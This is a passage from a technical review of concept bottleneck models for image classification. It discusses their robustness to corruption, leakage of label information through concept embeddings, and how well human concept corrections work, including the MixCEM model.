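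The next table gives accuracy on clean images and at the middle level of severity, averaged over the ten corruptions.

| Accuracy (%), clean / corrupted | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 / 50.7 | 55.4 / 41.0 |
| Linear probe | 79.7 / 56.7 | 81.4 / 59.1 |
| DCBM | 69.8 / 45.1 | 75.8 / 35.1 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 75.5 / 53.2 | 75.1 / 39.7 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 72.0 / 49.7 | 77.7 / 50.8 |

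The linear probe was more accurate than every bottleneck on both clean and corrupted images. On ImageNet, its lead on corrupted images came mainly from its higher accuracy on clean ones, since it lost 23 points to corruption and the bottlenecks lost 22 to 25. On CUB, the bottlenecks lost 27 to 41 points, compared with 22 for the probe.

The concepts changed even more than the labels. At the highest severity, the most active concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet images and 89% to 100% of CUB images, depending on the model. Few of the five most active concepts stayed the same. Meanwhile, the average cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted image vectors was 0.72 on ImageNet and 0.73 on CUB, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

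Small changes in the vectors can have large effects because the models standardize each concept score, dividing it by its usual spread across clean images. In one example, dead pixels lowered the score of DCBM's top concept for a photograph of a cockatoo from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The usual spread was 0.00003, so the standardized score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model predicted an egret.

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues conclude that the damage appears mainly in the concept scores and that the direction of the image vector is largely preserved. This may understate the damage to the vector. A cosine similarity of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees, and the linear probe, which has no concept layer, lost 23 points on ImageNet. The team acknowledges that its measurements do not show how much each stage contributes to the loss of accuracy.

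Some concepts were much more stable than others. For each concept, the team averaged how much its score changed between clean and corrupted copies of the training images, then dropped the least stable concepts and retrained the label predictor. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.5 points for all but one model, which lost 1.6. Dropping the same number of concepts at random never helped. Every bottleneck was still less accurate than the linear probe.

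The method requires corrupted copies of the training images, but not advance knowledge of the exact defect. The results were similar when the team left one type of corruption out of the stability measurement. All the corruptions were artificial, so it is unknown how well the method works with real camera faults.

### Random changes and deliberate attacks

Studies disagree partly because they change and measure different things. Sinha and colleagues found in 2023 that adversarial attacks, in which someone alters the input on purpose to cause an error, easily disrupt the concepts. Rasheed and colleagues found in 2024 that bottlenecks kept more of their accuracy under weak to moderate attacks. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile these findings by comparing a post-hoc bottleneck with a standard classifier built on the same network.

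The images came from a generator with named concepts inside it. Slightly changing the generator's random input produced small variations in the picture, while flipping a concept from present to absent changed a specific feature. The measure was how often each model's prediction changed. On generated birds, the bottleneck model's predictions changed more often than the black-box model's at every strength of change, but the difference was statistically significant only when five concepts were flipped. On RIVAL-10, a simpler task with ten classes, both models' predictions almost never changed.

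The pattern was different under deliberate attacks. The bottleneck was more robust than the standard classifier when the attacker altered the generator's random input, but less robust when the attacker altered the concepts. Stability also depended on the choice of concepts. On RIVAL-10, the bottleneck with 27 concepts was slightly more stable than the classifier under the largest number of flips, and the one with 36 was slightly less stable.

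These figures measure stability rather than accuracy. The team tested only generated images on which the two models initially agreed, and used the shared prediction as the reference even though it could be wrong. The results therefore help explain why earlier studies disagreed, but are weak evidence of how often either model would be right on real photographs.

### Can concepts show what changed?

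Defenders of concept models can reply that a bottleneck at least shows which concept has moved when something goes wrong. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, turned this idea into a test. For each concept, they compared the encoder's predictions on the original data with its predictions on new data, and computed a statistic t that grows with the difference. The share of concept i in the total change is then

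tᵢ / Σⱼ tⱼ.

If the statistics for size, shape and color are 6, 3 and 1, size accounts for 60% of the change.

This worked well on artificial images of simple shapes. When the team changed the sizes of the shapes, "scale" had the highest share, and when they moved the shapes, the horizontal and vertical positions did. A detector that used only a black box's predicted labels mostly missed the changes in size, because a network can learn to recognize shapes without retaining information about size.

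The encoder recognized size and shape perfectly in these images before the shift. On damaged photographs, the same test could be misleading. Noise doesn't change a cockatoo's feathers, but Zhang, Prasse and colleagues found that it reorders almost all the concept scores. The test would probably detect a change, but the concepts it listed as affected would reflect the encoder's mistakes rather than a change in the birds.

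Some simpler checks would not detect the corruption. In DCBM, the overall size of the concept scores changed by less than 0.1% even at the highest severity, and their entropy hardly changed. The order of the concepts did change, but the researchers measured this by comparing each corrupted image with its clean copy, which a deployed system doesn't have.

The altered birds in SUB pose the opposite problem, a real change that the encoder partly misses. If a population of yellow-crowned Blue Jays appeared, an encoder that detected 40% of the yellow crowns could still reveal the change across thousands of photographs, but would underestimate its size. For a single bird, the explanation would be wrong more often than right. In Bader and colleagues' study, one bottleneck with a separately trained encoder for each concept detected only 0.4% of the new features, so it would miss the change almost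 entirely.

A change in the predicted concepts is therefore a reason to check some of the new images by hand. If the predicted concepts are correct, the birds have changed, and if not, the encoder is predicting them wrongly. This check does not require a bottleneck, since a concept predictor could also run alongside a black box that predicts the label directly.

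## What embeddings carry beyond the concept, and whether it harms interpretability

A model can predict every concept correctly and still base the label on something else. This happens when the numbers that represent a concept also contain other information and the label predictor uses it. Researchers call this leakage. They broadly agree that concept embeddings leak, but disagree about whether leakage makes a model less interpretable.

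### Leakage, missing concepts and wrong concepts

Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it (a truth degree or a vector), and Y the label. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Espinosa Zarlenga defines task leakage as a representation that contains more information about the label than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

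Interconcept leakage is the same excess for another concept j:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

The comparison with the true concept matters because even a perfect representation of a concept contains some information about the label. For example, "yellow" helps to identify bananas, so the truth degree of "yellow" should help too.

Unlike leakage, incompleteness is a property of the concepts and the task, not of the model. On an incomplete task such as Dot, a hard bottleneck will be less accurate, while a leaky model can recover the lost accuracy. Leakage can also occur when the concepts are complete, because the label loss does not penalize it.

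A concept error occurs when a concept's truth degree is on the wrong side of 0.5. Counting these errors does not measure leakage, because an encoder whose errors are random does not leak, and an encoder can leak while getting every concept right.

### How 0.91 and 0.97 can encode the label

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of gulls and terns, all with white wings. The true concept "white wings" cannot help to tell them apart. But suppose the encoder outputs 0.91 for every gull and 0.97 for every tern. Both values mean "present", so the concept accuracy is 100%. A logistic regression could then use

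z = 100·(white wings) − 94,

which gives terns a score of 3 and gulls a score of −3. The probability of "tern" is 95% for the terns and 5% for the gulls. A person who looked at the weights would conclude that white wings are strong evidence for a tern, although every gull has them too.

Joint training favors this arrangement because the alternative has a higher total loss at most concept weights. Raising the gulls' truth degree to 0.97 would lower their concept loss by only 0.06, but the model could no longer distinguish the species, and its label loss would rise from 0.05 to 0.69. The change would lower the total loss only if the concept weight λ exceeded about 20. Even then, the model could still distinguish the species with a narrower gap between the truth degrees and a larger weight in the label predictor.

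A vector can carry far more extra information than a single truth degree. In the example above, the concept loss at least pushes both truth degrees toward 1. In a concept embedding model, the concept loss depends only on the truth degree, which comes from a single weighted sum of the numbers in c⁺ and c⁻. If each vector has 16 numbers, the 32 numbers can change in 31 independent directions without affecting the truth degree. For example, if the weighted sum used only the first number, the vectors (3, 5) for gulls and (3, −5) for terns would give the same truth degree, 0.95. The second number would identify the species without increasing the concept loss.

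### The 2021 experiments

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade knee x-rays through a bottleneck of only one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared these models with a predictor that received the concept's true value. If the bottleneck unit contained only its concept, the model should do no better than that predictor. The table gives the error (RMSE) for three of the concepts and for all ten together.

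| | Concept 2 | Concept 4 | Concept 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With only the tenth concept, the joint model was about as accurate as Koh and colleagues' network without a bottleneck. One number apparently carried almost everything the network could extract about the grade. The team kept λ = 1 from the ten-concept model, so the concept loss probably had less influence than it did with ten concepts. That may have made leakage worse, but the result still shows that a layer of named units does not by itself restrict what reaches the label predictor.

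The team also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg, even with independent training. This problem differs from leakage, because an encoder that infers leg color from the head uses the wrong evidence but may pass on nothing except leg color. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended, and cautioned that saliency methods may not suit these models.

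*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage, which had been attributed to joint training, also occurs when the label loss never affects the encoder. The experiment used handwritten digits with no fours or fives, and the only concepts for predicting whether a digit was odd or even were "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts are always absent, so their true values allow no better than 50% accuracy, but a label predictor trained on the two truth degrees reached 69%. The truth degree for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so it also partly indicates which other digit the image shows.

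In another test, the label was 1 if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had only two of them. The true values of those two concepts allow a ROC AUC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained model with two units reached 0.999, and each unit predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unnamed unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem. The new unit did not consistently represent that concept and sometimes contained information about the named ones. Removing correlations between the representations did not prevent leakage either, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

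Rounding truth degrees to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but systematic mistakes can still leak information. If an encoder wrongly predicts black wings for terns but never for gulls, the error identifies the species. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes/no concepts captured much of the structure of the digit images. A label predictor can learn to use leaked information only if it trains on predicted concepts, so rounding works best with independent training.

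### Measuring what a representation contains

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* proposes a score for each form of leakage. The concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the entropy of the label. The interconcept leakage score for concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

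Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a model's overall score is the average over its concepts or pairs of concepts.

For the gulls and terns, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept contains no information about the species, while the truth degree determines it, so CTL is 1. If the encoder instead output 0.97 for 90% of terns and 10% of gulls, and 0.91 for the rest, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the species would remain and CTL would be 0.53.

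The scores can detect differences between models that accuracy misses. Two of the team's models, which classified pictures of 3D shapes, predicted every concept and label correctly. When the team replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model stayed perfect, while the accuracy of the other, which had higher leakage scores, fell to about a third. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

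Leakage increased when the concept loss had a low weight, when the model used logits instead of truth degrees, and when concepts were missing. It also increased in seven of nine comparisons when the label predictor was linear but the true relation between concepts and label was not. Choosing a linear label predictor because it is easy to read can therefore make its inputs less trustworthy.

The team could not apply the scores directly to concept embeddings, because estimates of mutual information depend on the number of dimensions. It makes little sense to subtract an estimate for one yes/no value from an estimate for a 16-number vector. They instead reported the average of I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) without subtracting anything. This average includes the information that the concept legitimately provides, so the evidence for leakage comes from how the average varies between models. Models whose vectors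 contained more information about the label had higher label accuracy, but label accuracy did not track concept accuracy.

Stronger concept supervision reduced leakage in the truth degrees, as it does in bottleneck models, but it also made each vector more informative about other concepts. Some of this increase may be legitimate where concepts correlate, because a vector that represents "black crown" more accurately also predicts "black throat" better.

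The team also describes "alignment leakage", in which the vector that matches a concept's true value contains more information about the label than the other vector. For a bird with white wings, c⁺ is the matching vector and c⁻ is the other. This difference appeared on CUB and one artificial dataset, but not on three other datasets. RandInt is a plausible cause, since it often passes only the matching vector to the label predictor during training. Correcting a concept could then improve the prediction partly by selecting the vector with more information about the label.

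### Measuring what the prediction depends on

A vector can contain information that the label predictor ignores, so a second question is how much the prediction depends on it. Debot and Marra measure this with the Sidechannel Independence Score, which was low for DCR. To compute it, they replace the side channel's output z(x) with a value z̄ that is the same for every image:

SIS = share of images x with ŷ(c, z(x)) = ŷ(c, z̄).

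In a concept embedding model, the replacement gives every image the same c⁺ and c⁻ for each concept. Only the truth degrees still vary between images, so the model becomes an ordinary bottleneck. In the earlier banana example, the vector (0, 2) for "not round" gave "banana" a score of 2.5. If the constant vector replacing it were (0, −1) and nothing else changed, the score would fall to −0.5 and the prediction would flip, so this photograph would count against the model's independence.

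To reduce the dependence, Debot and Marra add a penalty to the training loss:

L_label + α·L_concept + β·D(p(y | c, z(x)), p(y | c, z̄)).

D measures how far apart the two predictions are, and β sets how much independence matters relative to accuracy. The method also rounds the concepts to 0 or 1 so that information cannot leak through the truth degrees instead.

The penalty can reduce accuracy only slightly. On CelebA, the best accuracy of a linear label predictor that received both named attributes and unnamed units fell from 84.94% without the penalty to 84.75% with it. Without the penalty, many of the ten largest weights for predicting "Young" belonged to unnamed units, while with it the large weights belonged to attributes such as "Gray Hair". These results come from the most accurate settings rather than the most independent ones, and stronger penalties reduced accuracy further.

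When the concepts are complete, how much a model must rely on the side channel to be accurate depends on its label predictor. On MNIST-Addition, models that used a neural network to predict the label could be accurate with almost no reliance on the side channel, though they still used it without the penalty. Models with a linear predictor needed the side channel to be accurate. In XOR, for instance, a linear predictor needs extra units for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", which the side channel can supply. The linear models therefore relied most on the side channel, which people cannot interpret, even though their final step was the easiest to read.

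The score may overstate how much models trained without the penalty depend on the side channel. For these models, Debot and Marra set z̄ to the average embedding, which may be unlike any vector the label predictor received in training. Some predictions may change because the average is unfamiliar. With the penalty, the model learns z̄ during training, which avoids much of this problem.

### The argument that leakage misleads

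The argument against leakage assumes that an explanation should name what the prediction depends on, and that embeddings let the prediction depend on more than the named concepts. If both are true, an explanation that lists only the concepts will mislead whenever the prediction uses other information in the embeddings.

The evidence for the second premise is strong. On Dot, concept embedding models are more accurate than the concepts alone allow, and Debot and Marra found that such models use their side channels when trained only for accuracy. The first premise is more open to dispute, since people often accept incomplete explanations. But leakage can also cause an explanation to attribute the effect of one thing to another, which is worse than omitting a reason.

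*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. One of its concepts is tumor grade, which describes how aggressive the tumor looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in its value for tumor grade, a doctor will believe the grade determined the recommendation. Correcting the grade would also change the hidden information about spread.

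Information beyond the concepts is easier to notice in a hybrid bottleneck, which holds it in unnamed units, than in a concept embedding, which holds it under a concept's name. A user who sees a large weight on an unnamed unit knows that something is unexplained.

When a decision tree or logistic regression is trained on embeddings, we can read its splits or weights, but the numbers they apply to have no meaning of their own. Suppose the embedding of "yellow" is (a, b) and the model computes 2a + 0b, so the second number seems irrelevant. The same information could be stored as u = a + b and v = a − b. The same calculation is then u + v, in which both numbers count equally. The weights change even though every prediction stays the same, so they depend as much on how the network happens to store its information as on what matters for the label.

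A linear label predictor does permit a better explanation. If w contains its weights for one concept, that concept adds

w·ĉ = w·c⁻ + p·w·(c⁺ − c⁻)

to the score. For the banana photographed from one end, this is 2 − 5p. A person can conclude that "round" counts against "banana" in this photograph, and by how much. But the 2 remains even if the concept is absent, and both numbers come from vectors that the network computed from the photograph. Another banana could have a different weight for "round", with no readable reason for the difference. Per-input rules in the Deep Concept Reasoner have the same problem.

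### The defense of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on concept embedding models, argued in June 2026 that researchers should control leakage rather than eliminate it. Concepts are usually incomplete in practice, which makes a strict bottleneck inaccurate, and people may not use an inaccurate model even if its explanations are clear. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability.

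The later paper *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the harm can be by comparing models on full and reduced sets of concepts. The last row gives the accuracy of a linear predictor that receives the true concept values.

| Accuracy (%) | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
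| Hard bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Concept embedding | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Black box | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| True concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

Avoiding leakage lowers performance by less than a point with the full concept sets, but by almost 24 points with nine animal concepts. In the nine-concept case, which is the situation the defense is about, even perfect concept predictions would leave a linear predictor far behind the black box.

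The bird results support it less directly. The true values of the 22 concepts are enough for 84.9% accuracy, well above the black box. The hard bottleneck reaches only 47.9%, so most of its errors must come from wrong concept predictions rather than missing concepts. The embeddings help by supplying other evidence about the species. More accurate concept predictions would also help, but species-level labels may make them hard to achieve.

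Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Divide the representation into the part that a correction changes, C̄, and the rest, R. Sufficiency requires R to contain all the information about the label that the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

Localization requires the useful information about each concept to be in the part that a correction changes:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

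where the subscript −i means all the concepts except i. To encourage both, training includes an additional label loss, computed after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. Under idealized conditions, minimizing this loss is equivalent to maximizing sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization to follow because it is simpler for the network to use the supplied concept values than to encode the same information again elsewhere.

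The main experiment used the 22 bird concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed units and the additional loss scored 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. The two models recognized the concepts about equally well, with average ROC AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45, and a hybrid without the additional loss shared only 2.01 with the independent bottleneck.

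Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that standard measures do not show the leaky model to be less interpretable, and that claims to the contrary cannot be tested until someone defines interpretability. The weights are good evidence that the hybrid uses the named concepts much as the independent model does, but weak evidence that its predictions depend mainly on those concepts. Five concepts with weights of 3 can add at most 15 to a score, while 500 unnamed units with weights of 0.1 add 50 if each has a value of 1. The unnamed units are also the most likely explanation for the hybrid's lead of 26 points.

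The concept AUC is weak evidence about leakage, because critics of leakage already hold that a model can leak while predicting its concepts accurately. The Sidechannel Independence Score would be a more relevant test. It reflects a narrow definition of interpretability, but a model can clearly fail it. The June 2026 experiments include no test of this kind.

### What a partial explanation is worth

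Finally, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that partial explanations are still useful. Experts also justify their judgments with incomplete lists of reasons. When concepts are missing, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions.

This last claim conflates explaining why an animal is a fox with explaining why a model predicted "fox". Nine animal concepts cannot fully explain why an animal is a fox rather than a wolf if both have the same nine values. But a hard bottleneck with a linear label predictor can fully explain why it predicted "fox", even when the prediction is wrong. A user can see that the concepts do not separate the two animals and discount the prediction. A leaky model would be right more often, but the user would not know what had decided between fox and wolf.

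The two sides therefore give opposite advice when concepts are missing. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* recommends first training several label predictors on the true concepts. If even complex predictors are inaccurate and no further concept labels are available, it recommends concluding that the data do not suit a concept-based approach. Espinosa Zarlenga would use a leaky model and see no reason to prefer a less accurate one. The choice depends on what the explanation is for. A birdwatcher who wants the right species and some features to look for loses little from leakage, but a doctor who must justify a treatment needs to know whether the listed findings were enough to produce the recommendation.

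Further work has also cast doubt on the criteria for benign leakage. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), prove that correcting a concept can make a model's predictions much worse even if the model satisfies localization exactly and comes arbitrarily close to sufficiency. The label predictor may have learned to combine the unnamed numbers with the *mistaken* concept value, so changing only the concept breaks the combination. Espinosa Zarlenga had already cautioned that the two conditions do not guarantee useful corrections, because their effect also depends on the label predictor. The new proof shows that corrections can do harm even with the best possible label predictor for the original representation.

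## Human correction of concepts on ordinary and shifted inputs

A person who can read an interpretable model's concepts should be able to correct the wrong ones and get a better answer. This is a practical test of the model, because readable concepts are of limited use if correcting them leaves the answer wrong. Most studies simulate the person by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels, then measure how much accuracy changes.

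### Correct and incorrect corrections on ordinary inputs

In 2020, Koh and colleagues corrected their ten x-ray concepts one at a time, in a fixed order they had chosen using held-out data. Correcting two concepts cut the error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent bottleneck was slightly less accurate than the others before any correction and the most accurate after all ten, because its label predictor was trained on true concept values. Corrections helped less when the label predictor was a single linear layer than when it was a small neural network, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why, since both were about equally accurate before correction.

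On the bird photographs, a simulated expert corrected only the concepts for visible features, in random order. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after the expert had corrected several groups of concepts. The researchers call these results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

In the 2022 experiments, random corrections helped concept embedding models a lot and hybrids very little. In 2025, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran a similar comparison on more tasks. The table gives accuracy before any correction and after correcting every concept.

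| Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | CUB | CUB, 25% of concepts | AwA2, 10% of concepts | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft bottleneck | 71.0 → 98.0 | 56.5 → 79.6 | 76.3 → 69.6 | 24.2 → 40.2 |
| Hybrid | 73.7 → 98.1 | 72.1 → 87.5 | 89.4 → 92.4 | 35.4 → 36.4 |
| Concept embedding | 76.7 → 98.8 | 74.4 → 92.1 | 90.1 → 96.7 | 34.9 → 54.8 |

This time, correcting concepts did improve the hybrid's accuracy on CUB, where it had 112 concepts and 50 unnamed units, compared with 1,680 unnamed units in 2022. On CelebA, where it had only six concepts and 200 unnamed units, correcting every concept raised its accuracy by one point. Corrections made the soft bottleneck less accurate on the reduced AwA2 task, probably because they removed useful information that had leaked into its truth degrees.

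The 2022 experiments also deliberately set concepts to the wrong values. Models with one number per concept quickly lost accuracy. Concept embedding models stayed accurate after a few mistakes and then declined, while the accuracy of hybrids hardly changed. Correct values had little effect on hybrids either, so their stability is no advantage. A model uses correct and mistaken corrections in the same way, so the more its predictions depend on corrections, the more a mistaken one reduces accuracy. Concept embedding models probably lose less accuracy because even the vector for the wrong value contains information about the label.

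### Leakage poisoning

The same information can reduce accuracy when the input is unusual. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set up to 10% of the color values in each test image to their maximum or minimum, producing black and colored specks. Without corrections, accuracy on CUB fell below 18% for every model. On the reduced AwA2 task, the concept embedding model reached only 35.5% with every concept corrected, compared with 96.7% on clean images, even though an expert who could still recognize the animal's features should have been able to repair the prediction.

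The team calls this leakage poisoning. In the earlier banana example, the label predictor gave the two numbers for "round" the weights −2 and 1, and everything else contributed 0.5. Correcting "round" to absent selected the vector c⁻ = (0, 2), which gave a score of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. Suppose that noise in the photograph changes c⁻ to (1.5, −0.5). The same correction now gives

z = 0.5 − 2·1.5 − 0.5 = −3.0,

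and a probability of 0.05. The person has entered the right value, but the vector that the correction selects comes from the damaged photograph. When the team plotted the embeddings for CUB, those of noisy images stayed apart from those of clean ones even after the correction of every concept.

A soft bottleneck does not have this problem. Correcting "round" to absent always passes a 0 to the label predictor, so once a person has corrected every concept, nothing from the photograph reaches the predictor. The model's accuracy is then the same on clean and noisy images. On the reduced AwA2 task it is 69.6%, nearly twice the embedding model's accuracy on noisy images but well below its accuracy on clean ones.

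### Bounded intervenability

How accurate should a model be after corrections? Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum, which they call bounded intervenability. If a person supplies the true values c_S of a set S of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only those values:

accuracy after correcting S ≥ Σ P(c_S) · max P(y|c_S).

On the artificial Dot task, the two true concept values are enough for 75% accuracy, so a model that has both should be at least that accurate, however noisy its input.

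The definition requires this for any test distribution, which is too strict. Even with perfect corrections, a fixed label predictor can fall below the bound if the relationship between the concepts and the label changes, or if the mix of cases becomes harder. The requirement is reasonable for appearance shift, where only the look of the inputs changes, as in the noise tests.

The bound conflicts with the goal of staying accurate when the concepts are incomplete. The label predictor then needs extra information from the image through a side channel, which must stay open after a correction so that useful evidence isn't lost. On a damaged image, however, the same channel carries misleading information past the correction, a problem called poisoning. Removing the channel would prevent this but reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The solution is to close the channel only when the input looks abnormal.

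### MixCEM

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed MixCEM (Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model) to do this. Like a concept embedding model, it has one vector for a concept's presence and another for its absence, but each vector is now the sum of two parts. The global part c̄ is the same for every image, and the input-specific part r(x) comes from the photograph:

c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p))·r⁺(x)  and  c⁻ = c̄⁻ + (1 − H(p))·r⁻(x).

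H(p) is the entropy of the truth degree p, in bits:

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

At p = 0.5, the entropy H(p) is 1 and the factor 1 − H(p) is 0, so only the global vector remains. At p = 0.99, the entropy is 0.08, so 92% of the input-specific part remains. The rationale is that damaged images make concept predictions less certain, as the team observed on noisy CUB photographs.

Suppose the global vector for "not round" is (0, 2) and the noisy photograph adds (1.5, −2.5), which in full would give the poisoned vector (1.5, −0.5) from before. If the noise moves the model's prediction for "round" to p = 0.5, the addition vanishes, so correcting the concept to absent selects (0, 2) and restores the probability of 0.92. But if the noise makes the model wrongly confident, at p = 0.99, the same correction selects about (1.38, −0.30) and the probability is only 0.07. It stays low because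 the correction changes which vector the model uses, but the original truth degree still sets the factor that scales the addition.

MixCEM therefore depends on truth degrees that reflect real uncertainty. After training, the team usually recalibrates them on validation images by fitting a small logistic regression for each concept. Because these images are ordinary, recalibration cannot guarantee that the model will be uncertain about damaged ones.

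The training loss has three terms:

L_task(y, f(ĉ)) + λ_c·L_concept + λ_p·L_task(y, f(c̄)).

The first two losses are the usual label and concept losses. The third is the label loss when the predictor f receives only global vectors, selected by the true concept values, which trains the model to predict labels without the input-specific parts. Training also randomly drops some of these parts and uses RandInt, the random corrections from the original concept embedding model.

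When the team removed the concept loss (λ_c = 0), corrections still raised accuracy considerably. The third term trains the label predictor to use the true concept values, whether or not the encoder can detect the concepts. A large gain from corrections therefore doesn't show that a model can detect its concepts.

### How well MixCEM responds to corrections

The next table gives accuracy on noisy images after every concept is corrected. IntCEM is a concept embedding model that receives corrections during training. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, and correcting a concept inserts a fixed vector that does not depend on the image. The last row is the team's estimate of the bound.

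| Accuracy on noisy images, all concepts corrected (%) | CUB | CUB, 25% of concepts | AwA2, 10% of concepts | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft bottleneck | 98.0 | 79.6 | 69.6 | 40.2 | 89.3 |
| Hybrid | 93.3 | 24.3 | 28.6 | 10.9 | 55.2 |
| Concept embedding | 96.1 | 44.6 | 35.5 | 11.8 | 75.3 |
| IntCEM | 99.7 | 78.0 | 42.1 | 33.2 | 82.9 |
| ProbCBM | 100.0 | 87.8 | 75.6 | 63.0 | 90.9 |
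| MixCEM | 99.9 | 90.4 | 83.7 | 62.5 | 88.9 |
| Estimated bound | 100.0 | 87.6 | 76.4 | 54.8 | 91.3 |

On the reduced AwA2 task, MixCEM beat the concept embedding model by 48 points. Most of this gain comes from avoiding poisoning, which ProbCBM's fixed vectors also do. MixCEM led ProbCBM by 8 points on that task and 3 on the reduced CUB task, but ProbCBM was slightly ahead on the other three tasks. A better reason to prefer MixCEM is that it avoids poisoning and is also accurate on ordinary images. Before any correction, it scored 88.7% on clean images in the reduced AwA2 task, while ProbCBM scored 67.1%.

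Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that MixCEM exceeded the bound on the reduced AwA2 task and on CelebA, which suggests that it still used helpful information from the noisy images. Only the AwA2 result supports this. On CelebA, a fully corrected ProbCBM, which uses only the true concepts, scored 63.0%, so the true bound must be at least that high. The team estimated the bound with a small neural network, and that estimate was evidently too low.

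The simulated corrections are also unrealistic for some concepts. The nine concepts in the reduced AwA2 task include "fierce" and "solitary". An expert could hardly judge these from a single photograph without first recognizing the animal, and would then not need the model.

Without corrections, MixCEM's lead over the concept embedding model was small compared with the drop in both models' scores under noise. Both scored above 74% on clean images in the reduced CUB task, but with noise in 5% of the color values, MixCEM scored 29.69% and the concept embedding model 24.08%. Above 10% noise, MixCEM was no better than the other models until someone corrected its concepts.

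On TravelingBirds, where each species appears against a new type of background at test time, MixCEM was the most accurate model with a quarter of the concepts, both with and without corrections. It beat IntCEM by more than 10 points when all concepts were correct. With the full concept set and no corrections, soft bottlenecks, hybrids and ProbCBM were all more accurate than MixCEM. The team suggests that fixed concept representations keep background information out, but this does not explain the hybrid's result, since its unnamed units can carry such information. MixCEM's safeguard may also help less here, because a clear photograph with a misleading background does not necessarily make the concept predictions uncertain.

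The team acknowledges two further weaknesses. If an image is so damaged that the expert cannot recognize a concept either, nobody can correct that concept and the poisoning may persist. When concepts are missing, corrections do not always restore full accuracy. On the reduced AwA2 task, a fully corrected MixCEM scored 98.5% on clean images and 83.7% on noisy ones.

### Is correcting concepts better than using a black box?

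A model can improve with corrections and still be less accurate than a black box. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore measure the gain, the model's accuracy after corrections minus the black box's accuracy. On their fictional robots, the black box was 88% accurate. The table shows results for an ordinary bottleneck that has all the relevant concepts, with three sources of corrections. The simulated expert and the language model were each right about 80% of the time.

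| Accuracy (%) | No corrections | At most one | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect corrections | 84.5 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Simulated expert | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
| Language model | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.6 |

Perfect corrections improved the concept-based model by about four points, almost all of it from the first concept corrected. With the simulated expert's corrections, the model matched the black box after one correction but did worse than the black box after more. An expert who is right 80% of the time adds more errors than they fix when they overrule a detector that is right more often.

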